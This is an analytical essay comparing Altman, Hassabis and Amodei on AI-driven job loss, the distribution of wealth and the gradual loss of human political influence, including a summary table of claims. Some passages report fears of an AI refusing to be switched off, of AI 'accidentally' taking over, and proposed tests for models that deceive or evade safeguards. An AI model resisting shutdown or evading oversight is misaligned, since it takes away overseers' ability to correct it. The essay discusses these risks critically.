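In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman calls the loss of whole classes of jobs one of the "very hard parts" of the transition. He thinks the world will be getting rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they never could before. He expects people to find new things to do and new things to want, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He argues that people also have a lasting advantage over AI because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines.

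He then imagines how a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would view today's jobs. The farmer would see people with plenty of food and unimaginable luxuries and think they were playing games to entertain themselves. Altman hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt that the people doing them will find them important and satisfying.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects permanent unemployment merely because they can't think of any new jobs, since the farmer couldn't have imagined today's jobs either. But it doesn't show that new jobs will exist, because the farmer's descendants moved into work that machines couldn't do. It also doesn't show that future jobs will give workers as much power as present ones do. An office job may look like a game to a farmer, but the employer loses money when the office worker goes on strike. If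 people who have everything they need perform for one another to gain status, they may be busy and happy without anyone in power depending on them.

Altman gave more detail in July 2025, when he answered questions from Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, and an audience from the financial industry. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he began by saying that nobody knows what will happen to the labour market. He thought the world already had far too little labour, citing patients who wait an hour to see a doctor. He also described an Uber driver who used ChatGPT to write contracts, answer customers and plan the marketing for a small business. Altman said the driver took no one's job, because he could never have paid for lawyers or support staff and the business would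 have failed without ChatGPT.

His main example was programming. He said programmers had become ten times more productive while their salaries were rising, and that the world wanted perhaps a hundred or a thousand times more software. If demand for software grows a hundredfold and each programmer's output grows tenfold, the world needs ten times as many programmers.

The result changes if productivity keeps rising. Earlier in the same conversation, Altman said he had used an unreleased model to finish a home-automation program in five minutes, a job for which he would have paid a top programmer for 20 to 40 hours. That is 240 to 480 times faster. If all programming sped up that much, a hundredfold increase in demand would leave work for between a fifth and two-fifths of today's programmers, while a thousandfold increase would require two to four times as many. One small task doesn't show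 how much programming as a whole will speed up, and Altman's figures for demand are guesses. But his optimism depends on demand growing faster than productivity, which he expects to rise very fast.

For jobs that AI can do entirely, Altman's argument relies on people preferring to deal with other people. He said ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, but he didn't want to entrust his health to it without a human doctor involved. Amodei drew nearly the opposite lesson from his sister's experience with Claude. Altman also said AI customer support was so good that he didn't mind at all that no person was on the line, and that this category of work was "totally, totally gone". The preference is therefore strong in some services and absent in others. Altman didn't estimate how many jobs it would protect. He expected robots to start taking over physical work within three to seven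 years.

Altman has consistently said that people will find new things to do in the long run. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him telling the podcaster Adam Grant that "we always find new jobs". That autumn he said he was willing to bet on "human drives being what they are", according to Futurism's *Altman Reality*. Hiner's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* quotes him saying in December 2025 that "you just don't bet against evolutionary biology". People's wish to be useful and to compete is a good reason to think they will stay active, but whether anyone will pay them for it depends on what AI can do and on who has money to spend.

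### How wide access is supposed to spread power

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman argues that the world should first solve the alignment problem, which he defines as a robust guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of a failure is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own longer-term wishes. The world should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Society would set broad limits, and users would have a lot of freedom within them. Altman accepts that some things will go badly wrong, but he trusts a large number of people to notice mistakes and adapt faster than a small group could.

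This order is sensible because hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so a small flaw in one of them can do damage everywhere at once. But it also creates a dangerous period in which whoever solves alignment first will have a superintelligence that nobody else has, and will then have to share it. Altman writes in the same essay that AI may compress a decade of research into a year or a month, so a lead of a few months could be enormous. He doesn't explain what would make the leader give up that lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected to the essay's general confidence and wrote that the default is for everything to be "not fine".

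Altman reasons that if both tasks succeed, everyone will have strong AI and be able to do things that used to take a large organisation, so no small group will be able to dominate the rest. Part of this argument is clearly right. A tenant who gets good legal advice from an AI is harder to cheat, and an activist with many AIs doing research can find out what a ministry is doing.

Altman's argument assumes that access to AI gives people influence. But influence in a dispute depends on how much AI each side has, and a tenant's landlord can use it too. Most people would also be using AI that belongs to someone else, who can raise the price or change how it behaves. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028 (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe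 from AI*). If that happens, the owners of the data centres will control most of the world's thinking, even if they rent it out cheaply. Openly released models would reduce this dependence, but people would still need computers to run them.

Altman also assumes that other people will still want what a person with AI can provide. He writes that everyone will be "limited by good ideas", and that people who have ideas but can't build anything are about to do well. But in the same essay he predicts that AI systems will probably be producing novel insights in 2026. If AI also has good ideas, customers can ask it directly instead of going to a person. People without paid work would then have less money to spend on AI, and the compute budget he mentioned in February would become much more important.

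### Leaders who follow advice they cannot understand

At the Federal Reserve conference, Altman described a very different way to lose influence. An audience member asked what kept him up at night, and he named three fears. The first was that a hostile group might get superintelligence before others can defend themselves. The second was that an AI might refuse to let people switch it off. The third was that AI models "kind of accidentally take over the world" without turning against anyone, which he found harder to imagine but "quite scary". In that scenario, the models become part of everything, people rely on them without understanding what they do, and society drifts in a strange direction although nobody means any harm.

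He explained this with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a person and a computer working together could beat either one alone, because the computer suggested ten moves and the person chose the best. By Altman's account, this advantage lasted two or three months. Then the programs became so strong that the human partner, who no longer understood the position, only made the play worse.

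Altman asked what would happen if a president of the United States could do no better than follow the recommendation of "ChatGPT-7", a future model, and couldn't understand it either. He also imagined handing OpenAI over to the model because he could no longer make better decisions about how to run the company. He said each choice might be right on its own, but together they would mean society had transferred much of its decision-making to a system it doesn't fully understand.

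Altman said that some young people already felt unable to make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything and doing what it advised. He thought it would be "bad and dangerous" for people to live as AI tells them, even if the advice were better than any human therapist's. This dependence is a serious problem for his theory that wide access to AI spreads power. These young people already have the access he wants everyone to have, and wide access does nothing to prevent such dependence and may make it worse.

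The chess example also supports the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that competition pushes people out of decisions, although Altman didn't draw that conclusion.

He was speaking without a script, but he has returned to the subject. According to the summary of his October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he worries more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover. In New Delhi he said superintelligence would eventually run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me". His November 2026 joint statement with Brockman addresses the same fear by calling for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

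### What he said about labour and capital in 2026

Altman's views on jobs seemed to swing back and forth in 2026, mostly because he was talking about different periods. In *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Altman had called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer" in December 2025, but also quotes him saying that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment".

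On 11 March 2026, at a conference held by the investment company BlackRock, Altman went further than he had in *Three Observations*. He said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if people in many current jobs can't "outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. He offered no solution, saying that if there were an easy answer everyone agreed on, "we'd have done it by now".

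In the same talk, he still wanted to "flood the world with intelligence". He described entrepreneurs in India trying to build "zero person" start-ups, in which AI writes the software, handles the legal work and answers customers. These founders have the individual power he hoped for in 2025, and they employ nobody. The Uber driver's business added to the economy without taking anyone's job, but a zero-person firm can eliminate every job at an ordinary firm it competes with.

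Allen and VandeHei (2026) report in *Axios AM* that Altman, in an April interview with the news site, said superintelligence was so close and so disruptive that America needed a new social contract on the scale of the Progressive Era and the New Deal. Those reforms of the early 1900s and the 1930s gave Americans many of their labour protections and much of their welfare state. "New social contract" is the reporters' paraphrase. The direct quotations cover cyberattacks, engineered diseases and the need for a serious debate over OpenAI's policy ideas, of which Altman said "Some will be good. Some will be bad." The interview is therefore good evidence that he wanted large reforms, but weaker evidence of what he thought they should achieve.

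On 26 May, Altman told Matt Comyn, the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. He had expected it to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's warning, in a speech at the Vatican the same week, that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale".

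Altman gave two reasons for the change. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More* reports that he had underestimated how "jagged" the models would be, meaning that they do some things extremely well but struggle with long, complex work. Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, writes that he had also underestimated the "human part" of employment, and that automatic replies to Slack messages and emails had helped convince him.

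These reasons differ in how long they would protect jobs. If jobs survive because the models can't yet handle long tasks, the protection is temporary, and Altman had said in March that companies would very soon trust AI agents with work lasting several weeks. If jobs survive because people want to deal with people, the protection could last much longer. His admission concerns the speed of entry-level job losses and leaves open the question he had raised in March about what happens to labour's power once people can't compete with a chip.

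### What OpenAI concedes in its policy papers

OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" on 6 April 2026, the same day as the Axios interview. Altman promoted the paper, but OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* says the company's policy and research teams developed the ideas. It calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

OpenAI writes that the transition to superintelligence has already begun. Its models have progressed from tasks that take a person minutes to tasks that take hours, and it expects them to take on projects that last months. It warns of disruption to entire industries, misuse, loss of control and concentrated power. The company thinks markets usually spread prosperity well enough, but that governments have to do more when a technology creates problems existing institutions can't manage. It says reformers had to mediate "between capital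 and labor" after industrialisation, and it expects superintelligence to require even more ambitious policy.

The most important admission is OpenAI's warning, quoted in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, that economic gains may "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI", even while AI becomes more powerful and more people use it. This contradicts a simple version of Altman's argument, in which wide use is enough to spread wealth and power, because a few shareholders can collect the profit from a product that a billion people use.

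OpenAI also limits what it means by access. In a passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the company writes that some systems may need to be controlled for safety, and that taking part in the economy shouldn't require the most powerful models. It says people should have useful, affordable AI that gives them "real influence at work, in markets, and through democratic processes". This is a reasonable precaution against misuse, but it would leave those who control the strongest systems with an advantage over everybody else, whereas Altman had promised "unlimited genius" for all in *Three Observations*. The company's economic proposals, including a public wealth fund that would pay returns to citizens, are partly meant to address the gains that would stay in few hands even with wide access.

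OpenAI developed the case for access further in *The Participation Economy*, a paper for G20 ministers dated 2 September 2026. OpenAI argues that to use skills such as software development, design and market research, most people used to have to join an organisation, hire one or raise the money to build one. AI agents, which can work through a task on their own, offer these skills to individuals. A nurse or a mechanic could turn their knowledge into a product without first assembling a technical team, and could test it before risking much money. OpenAI reports that at least 4 million Americans were running, starting or only planning businesses with help from ChatGPT.

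A person who can get programming and legal work from agents needs an institution less, but the institution also needs employees less. The company acknowledges part of this danger, warning that entry-level jobs may disappear before young people find other ways to learn a profession, and that some workers may direct agents while agents manage other workers. It proposes a good test for any use of AI at work: whether that use expands what people can "initiate, decide, create, or own", or mainly helps an institution monitor and control them.

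OpenAI says in the paper that access alone will not spread the gains. It expects a "conversion gap" between those who can turn AI into useful work and income and those who can't, and its own data already suggest one. In January 2026, the firms in the top tenth by AI use generated 2.6 times as much model output per active user as firms in the middle, and by June the ratio was 8.3. Output is a poor measure of value, because a wasteful system also produces a lot of text, but the figures show that use can become much more unequal among companies that all have access. OpenAI attributes the gap partly to better training, tools and organisation. It concludes that markets may not close it without help, and warns that "concentrated intelligence can become concentrated power".

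### The "Intelligence Age" blog

The most direct account of structural disempowerment on OpenAI's website comes from an employee, writing on "Intelligence Age", a blog that the company's new Strategic Futures team launched on 20 August 2026. Ball (2026) opens *Introducing Intelligence Age* by saying that the post gives his own views, not necessarily those of OpenAI or its other employees, and that the same will generally apply to later posts. So it would be wrong to attribute his argument to Altman or the company.

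Ball argues, much as Kulveit and colleagues do, that a state might no longer need to bargain with its population once it can automate its forces and offices and draw its revenue from data centres. People could lose their power even if they still voted and their constitution still said they were free. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written protections with no real power behind them.

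Altman's case for wide access is mostly about what people can do with AI. Ball exposes a gap in it by asking what the state still needs from people. A brilliant AI assistant may make a citizen much more capable, but a government that gets its money from data centres and its security from machines can still ignore that citizen.

Ball wants a balance in which no person, company or small group can dominate the rest, and compares it to the American founders' plan to set ambitious people against one another. He doesn't think AI should be decentralised as far as possible, because a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm millions would also be intolerable. He wants human institutions to keep the leading role in world affairs, and individuals to keep their autonomy even if that means giving up some security and economic growth. He offers these as principles to guide research, and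 says his team has many more questions than answers.

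## Hassabis: plenty can be shared, but purpose is the harder problem

Hassabis has written far less than Amodei or Altman about what AI will do to work and wealth, and he has expressed most of his views on both in interviews. The only substantial text he signed alone is his July 2026 essay, posted on X and LinkedIn, and only one paragraph of it deals with economics. He expects AI to create enough wealth for everyone and worries more about what will give people purpose.

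Hassabis made all his forecasts about work while running Google DeepMind. He stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026, three weeks after the essay. The move came during a major restructuring that followed delayed models and prominent departures, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* reports that he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory.

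### The July essay

Hassabis argues that AGI is probably only a few years away and will be a bigger change than the internet, comparable to fire or electricity. AI has already caused problems for cybersecurity, and he expects biological and nuclear risks to follow. Later, people will have to keep control of systems that improve themselves. He is confident that researchers can solve these technical problems if they have enough time, but they don't, because companies and countries are racing each other and building models faster than anyone can understand them.

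Hassabis proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates Wall Street brokers with industry funding and government oversight. The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as "frontier-class". Developers would submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. The companies would help design the first tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them private so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

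Once the tests proved reliable, companies would have to pass them before deploying any frontier model in the United States, including open models and models built abroad. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

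This framework doesn't address wages or who owns the machines. The slowdown could help with those problems only by giving people more time to solve them. Hassabis raises them near the end of the essay, asking "what sorts of new economic models will be needed to help everyone thrive" once scarcity is over. He also asks what values people will want to live by, what meaning and purpose will be, and "how might even the human condition itself change". He writes that technologists cannot and should not settle these questions alone, and he doesn't try to answer them.

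### Better jobs first, then uncharted territory

Hassabis explained his comparison with the Industrial Revolution in a conversation with Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin (transcript in McDowell, 2026). Ten times the impact in a decade instead of a century would mean a hundred times as much change per year, and he thought even this was probably an underestimate. He didn't say what he was measuring, so the figure can't be tested.

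Nevertheless, he expects the labour market to behave as it has before for the next few years. In a June 2025 Wired interview quoted in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025), he said new technologies generally create new jobs that "are actually better". He expected AI to make workers "a little bit superhuman", and thought people would still want other people for some work, because "you wouldn't want a robot nurse". Altman also relies on this preference for other people.

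In January 2026, on a Davos panel with Amodei that the World Economic Forum transcribed, Hassabis said AI might begin to affect junior jobs and internships that year, and that he could perhaps feel a slowdown in hiring at his own company. But he believed that new tools, available to almost everyone for almost nothing, could more than make up for this. He would tell undergraduates to become extremely good at using them, since even the people building the models hadn't had time to explore everything the models could do. He thought this might teach students more than a traditional internship would.

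This is good advice for an individual student but less reassuring for a whole class of graduates, because an internship also pays a wage and gives an employer a reason to hire the intern afterwards. Graduates who have taught themselves to use the tools still need an employer or customers of their own. Hassabis suggested at Stanford that there might be more small entrepreneurial ventures and fewer big companies, but said he didn't know.

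At Davos, Hassabis limited his optimism about jobs to roughly the next five years. After AGI arrives, he said, "we would be in uncharted territory". He doesn't predict permanent unemployment or claim that better jobs will keep appearing.

His dates make the good period shorter than it sounds. At Stanford he told students that AI would make them almost "super powered" for at least the next ten years (until at least 2036). In the same conversation he predicted AGI in 2030, give or take a year. If both are right, at least half of the promised decade falls in the period he calls uncharted. He could reply that the economy will take years to change after AGI arrives. His colleagues Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) offer support for this in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, where they argue that the transformation depends on how well AI agents coordinate as well as on how skilled each one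 is. But such a delay would be hard to reconcile with a change ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution.

### Radical abundance

Hassabis told Wired that if everything goes well, AGI should bring "an era of radical abundance". He expects this to come from science, with AGI working on what he calls "root-node problems", such as cheap clean energy, whose solutions open up many others. Better materials could lead to better solar power or to fusion, and new medicines could cure major diseases. Eventually people would use resources from the rest of the solar system, so one person's gain would no longer have to be another's loss.

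His model for this is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After about 50 years of laboratory work, biologists had determined roughly 150,000 protein structures. AlphaFold predicted about 200 million, and Google DeepMind put them in a free public database. Hassabis said that three million researchers in 190 countries use these predictions. Some of them study diseases that drug companies neglect because the patients are poor. These researchers could skip years of preparatory work and start developing drugs.

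AlphaFold shows that AI can remove a scientific bottleneck and that a company can give the result away. It is weaker evidence about energy or materials, because a fusion plant needs land, equipment and funding, while a protein structure is a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

The abundance may also arrive some time after the job losses. In February 2026 Hassabis told Fortune that a "new golden era of discovery" would come in 10 to 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*), which means between 2036 and 2041. Eight months earlier he had told Wired that people would begin travelling to the stars in 2030. On the timeline he gave Fortune, junior workers could wait a decade or more for the abundance that is supposed to compensate them, and Hassabis has not said how they should support themselves until then.

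### Where he and Amodei agreed and differed at Davos

Amodei told the Davos audience that he and Hassabis might be saying the same thing about jobs, apart from their timelines. Both saw the first effects on junior work and accepted that labour markets can adapt. They also believed that people could manage the technical dangers of AI if laboratories worked together, and both would have liked more time.

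Amodei and Hassabis disagreed about how soon AI would be able to improve itself without people. Amodei estimated one or two years, roughly as he had in *The Adolescence of Technology*, because models that write code would speed up the building of the next models. Hassabis kept to his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He agreed that AI could soon automate much of coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. He expected slower progress in the natural sciences, where somebody may have to run an experiment, and in robotics, which needs hardware. He also thought the models still lacked the creativity to come up with a new theory or ask the right question.

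Amodei and Hassabis disagree about the next five years mostly because they expect AGI at different times. Amodei feared that within one to five years AI would overwhelm people's ability to adapt, while Hassabis expected better jobs to appear over the same period. But even if they agreed on when AGI will arrive, they would still differ about what comes after it. Amodei expects displaced workers to find no comparable work, whereas Hassabis leaves that question open.

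They also had different ideas about how to gain time. Hassabis wanted countries to agree on minimum safety standards, and said a slightly slower pace would help society "get this right". Amodei thought an enforceable agreement with China was very hard to reach. He wanted the United States to stop selling China advanced chips. Then only the Western laboratories would need to slow down, and he was very confident that he and Hassabis could work that out.

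### Why purpose might be harder than sharing

At Davos, Hassabis said there might be ways to distribute the new wealth more fairly, and that the economic question "may be easier to solve, strangely, than what happens to the human condition". At Stanford he again called the questions of meaning and virtue "even harder".

If an economy grows tenfold, a tenth of its output equals everything it produces today. A government could then give every citizen today's average income with a 10% tax, and the owners of the machines would still be far richer than they are now. Governments already know how to collect taxes and pay pensions, but not how to give people a purpose. People who agree that nobody should go hungry still disagree about what makes a life worth living. Jobs also provide things that a payment can't replace, such as a daily routine and the knowledge that somebody needs you.

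Levin mentioned the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that within a hundred years rich countries could solve the economic problem, and that people would then have to learn how to use their freedom. Those countries became several times richer, roughly as he expected. But they still have poor people, which suggests that having more to share doesn't make sharing easy.

Hassabis's own remarks also weaken his claim that purpose is the harder problem, because they give better grounds for hope about purpose than about distribution. He is optimistic about purpose because people already devote themselves to art and extreme sports without much thought of economic gain, and may one day explore the stars. About distribution he said, "I don't know if we have the right institutions to do that." Retired people also support his optimism about purpose, since many of them live contentedly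 without a job, though usually after decades of having one.

### Who would own the abundance

Even if energy and medicine were plentiful, their owners could still decide what to charge and whom to supply. AlphaFold was free because Google's executives agreed to give it away, and Hassabis said he didn't think every company would have done the same. His plans for Isomorphic Labs rely on a similar choice. If AI cuts the cost of developing a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less, the company could sell treatments in rich countries and use the profits to cure neglected diseases without seeking a return. That would do a great deal of good, but patients in poor countries would depend on the company's leaders choosing to continue.

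Hassabis accepts that AI's benefits won't spread widely by themselves. He said at Stanford that it would be wrong for only a few people, companies or nations to gain from AI, and asked, "how's that going to be done?" He thinks the world will need a new economic system, and doubts it will be "any of the ones we've tried", because people designed those for scarcity. He has complained repeatedly that economists aren't taking the problem seriously enough. He has not said who should own or tax the machines.

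International sharing is harder still, since an American tax would not help a worker in Nigeria unless America sent the money abroad. In the July essay, Hassabis hopes his standards body would lead countries to agree on managing the worst risks while giving everyone access to AI's benefits. He had been gloomier at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when he said rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them. "Just look at climate," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). "There seems to be less cooperation." Countries have a strong common interest in preventing an AI disaster but less reason to share profits, so they could succeed in agreeing on safety without sharing the wealth.

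### Lost work and political influence

Hassabis doesn't connect lost work with lost political influence in the July essay, at Davos or at Stanford. He discusses jobs as a source of income and meaning, but not of the bargaining power that Amodei thinks democracy depends on. When the Davos moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, asked about a popular backlash against AI, he called people's fears reasonable and said the industry should produce more benefits as clear as AlphaFold's. He treated the public as a force that companies have to win over, but didn't ask whether people would keep that influence if the economy stopped needing their work.

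The omission matters because, if people lose their bargaining power along with their jobs, they will find it harder to demand a share of the new wealth, and distribution may no longer be the easier problem. Hassabis told Levin that the laboratories are in a prisoners' dilemma, in which any company that takes longer to make a model safe gives an advantage to one that doesn't. Employers deciding whether to keep their staff could face the same pressure, but he didn't extend the argument to them.

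His silence doesn't show that he rejects the idea, and nobody asked him about it in either conversation. Jacobs and Imas (2026), economists at Google DeepMind, consider something close to it in *Economic Policy for AGI*, where they judge policies by their effect on "agency and democratic empowerment" as well as on welfare. In late November 2026, Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, were debating whether people could lose their authority over society's future, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future*. On 1 December, Hassabis endorsed remarks on AI by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called the regulation and governance of AI very important, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

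## How fully the texts describe structural disempowerment

Amodei comes closest to describing structural disempowerment, but he states only three of its seven claims outright. Altman states one and Hassabis none. They touch on several of the others, often by giving an example without drawing the general conclusion.

In the table, "stated" means a leader asserts the claim in general terms. "Touched on" means he gives an example of it, raises it as a possibility or mentions it to disagree with it. Amodei's quotations all come from *The Adolescence of Technology*. Altman's remark about reversibility comes from TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, which reports his warning that AI could go "really wrong" in two ways, one of which is that people lose control of the future.

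| Claim | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people lose their work | Stated: AI could "displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" | Stated: the loss of whole classes of jobs is one of the "very hard parts" ("The Gentle Singularity") | Touched on: first effects on junior jobs (Davos), but new jobs that "are actually better" (Wired) |
| The loss lasts | Stated: AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" | Touched on, and rejected: "we always find new jobs" (podcast with Adam Grant) | Touched on: "uncharted territory" after AGI (Davos) |
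| Economic weight carries political weight | Stated: democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for people | Touched on: labour's position changes if people can't "outwork a GPU" (BlackRock conference) | Absent |
| Competition is enough | Touched on: harm through "normal business incentives" | Touched on: models could "accidentally take over the world" (Federal Reserve conference) | Touched on: laboratories are in a prisoners' dilemma (Stanford) |
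| States and culture are affected too | Touched on: a few people could "operate a drone army"; AI might "invent some new religion" | Touched on: a president who can only follow "ChatGPT-7" (Federal Reserve conference) | Absent: he asks how "the human condition itself" might change, but not who would shape it (July essay) |
| The losses reinforce each other | Touched on: "perverse incentives" tie AI companies to government | Absent | Absent |
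| The result is hard to reverse | Touched on: AI-enabled repression would be "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow" | Touched on: "We can't get it back" (TechRadar) | Absent |

The three leaders differ most clearly on the claim about economic and political weight. Altman nearly made it in his March 2026 remark about labour and capital, but he was talking about workers and owners, and didn't say what would happen between citizens and their governments.

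### Amodei looks for someone who seizes power

Amodei writes far more about who might deliberately seize power than about the link between economic and political leverage. He ranks the possible threats, with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one. He fears that these actors could use autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and an AI strategist he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

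His defences fit this list. He wants to keep advanced chips from China, arm democracies with AI, bar democratic governments from using it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, create an international taboo against the worst abuses, and watch AI companies closely. These measures target abuses and attempts to seize power, so they would not stop a tax office from replacing its clerks with cheaper software or a parliament from relying on AI to draft its laws.

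Amodei explains one part of the mechanism well. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and he points out that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. An automated army would have no such limits. He adds that democracies could also get around their own safeguards because AI tools need so few operators, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive may have to oversee these tools.

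Kulveit and colleagues describe a second check, which Amodei leaves out. A government that recruits its soldiers and police from the population can't harm that population too much, because the soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. This risk restrains a government before it gives any cruel order, and it disappears when machines replace the recruits.

Militaries could replace people with AI even without a would-be dictator. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will replace human operators because AI is faster and possibly cheaper, and that operations will then become too complex for anyone to oversee properly. It suggests that each country's best option might be to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. It also raises the question of whether military AI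 could leave room for the kind of human disobedience that helped prevent nuclear war. Engineers might build a weapon that refuses unlawful orders, but whoever trained it would decide which orders it refused.

### OpenAI sees two dangers and leaves out a third

In *Our principles*, Altman describes two possible futures, one in which a "small handful of companies" controls superintelligence and one in which power is decentralised among people. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he named loss of control over AI and concentrated power as the two main risks. Structural disempowerment is a further possibility, in which most people lose their influence even though many companies compete and their AI systems obey the companies.

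Altman and OpenAI came closer to describing structural disempowerment in November. Altman rejected a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026). EconoTimes reported that he thought control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. In a joint statement, he and Brockman then conceded that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). This is an important change from "The Gentle Singularity", where Altman wanted to solve alignment and then distribute superintelligence widely.

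Kulveit and colleagues agree with OpenAI that alignment is insufficient. But while OpenAI fears a system too intelligent for people to understand, their concern is that institutions will no longer need people, and for that to happen, an AI only has to match the workers it replaces. OpenAI's proposed limit on how far AI may surpass people would still let companies replace their staff with models just below it.

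The statement is also inconsistent about competition. OpenAI writes that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", but Constantin reports that it also argues for shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. Competition can have both effects. Competition between AI companies can keep any one of them from dominating, while competition between their customers pushes each customer to employ fewer people. Altman and Pachocki had written in June that "entirely automating everything" is not the future they want (TechRadar, *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*). If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, that future could arrive even though nobody wants it.

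Hassabis writes more about what will give people purpose than about who will make decisions, and he doesn't discuss what would make companies and governments listen to people.

### What all three leave out

None of the leaders says that competition will push every firm and state to remove people from its decisions, though all three describe such pressure in their own industry. Amodei, for example, fears that AI companies will drop their costly protections against bioweapons if rivals do. He also expects start-ups with few employees to displace slower companies. He doesn't apply the same reasoning to governments, although they would have a strong reason to automate under his plan for democracies to stay ahead of autocracies in AI.

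Governments would have other reasons to replace officials with AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that an AI administrator works around the clock and, if the government controls it successfully, doesn't take bribes or build a power base. Many citizens would welcome an honest and efficient administrator, but they might not notice that they had also lost the official who could bend a rule or refuse to enforce a bad one.

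The leaders also don't describe a state that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers. Amodei discusses a state that doesn't need soldiers, but he treats taxes as a way to share wealth, not as a reason for governments to care about the people who pay them. Ball gives the fullest account of such a state on any of the three companies' websites, and he was speaking for himself.

Amodei goes further than the others on culture and discusses AI-made religions and addictive chatbots. In these examples, AI makes things for people. Kulveit and colleagues also consider AI as the audience. Writers and musicians already adapt to the algorithms that recommend their work, and they might eventually work mainly for AI audiences. Ideas might then spread because AI can easily understand and copy them. Kulveit and colleagues compare human culture in such a world to the Indigenous cultures of North America, which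 remain marginal in the countries around them even though their artists now have better tools and reach more people than ever.

Speed makes this worse. Societies took decades to learn about email spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. AI could produce new dangers of this kind faster than people learn to recognise them.

The texts almost entirely omit the feedback between the economy, the state and culture. Amodei describes one link, in which governments come to depend on the growth that AI companies provide. He also calls AI a "glittering prize" and says it involves so much money that even simple rules are politically hard to pass. But he relies on progressive taxation to correct the concentration of wealth, even though the government that would have to pass the tax would be under the influence of AI companies.

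*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a feedback loop inside government. AI systems direct public money toward whatever attracts attention, which makes careful human discussion look slow and expensive. Officials therefore delegate more decisions to AI, lose the ability to make them, and eventually can't challenge the systems' decisions. The scenario is set around 2049, so it shows how such a loop could work but is not evidence that one has begun.

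### Whether the omissions are faults

The leaders have no duty to repeat a disputed thesis. Hassabis's July essay is mainly about a standards body, so we can infer little about his beliefs from its omission of political leverage. Amodei could defend his omissions on principle. He rejects the idea that AI will inevitably seek power, saying it rests on a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives", and he says that people often underestimate how easily clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong. The same objection could also apply to the case for gradual disempowerment, which is an argument about incentives too.

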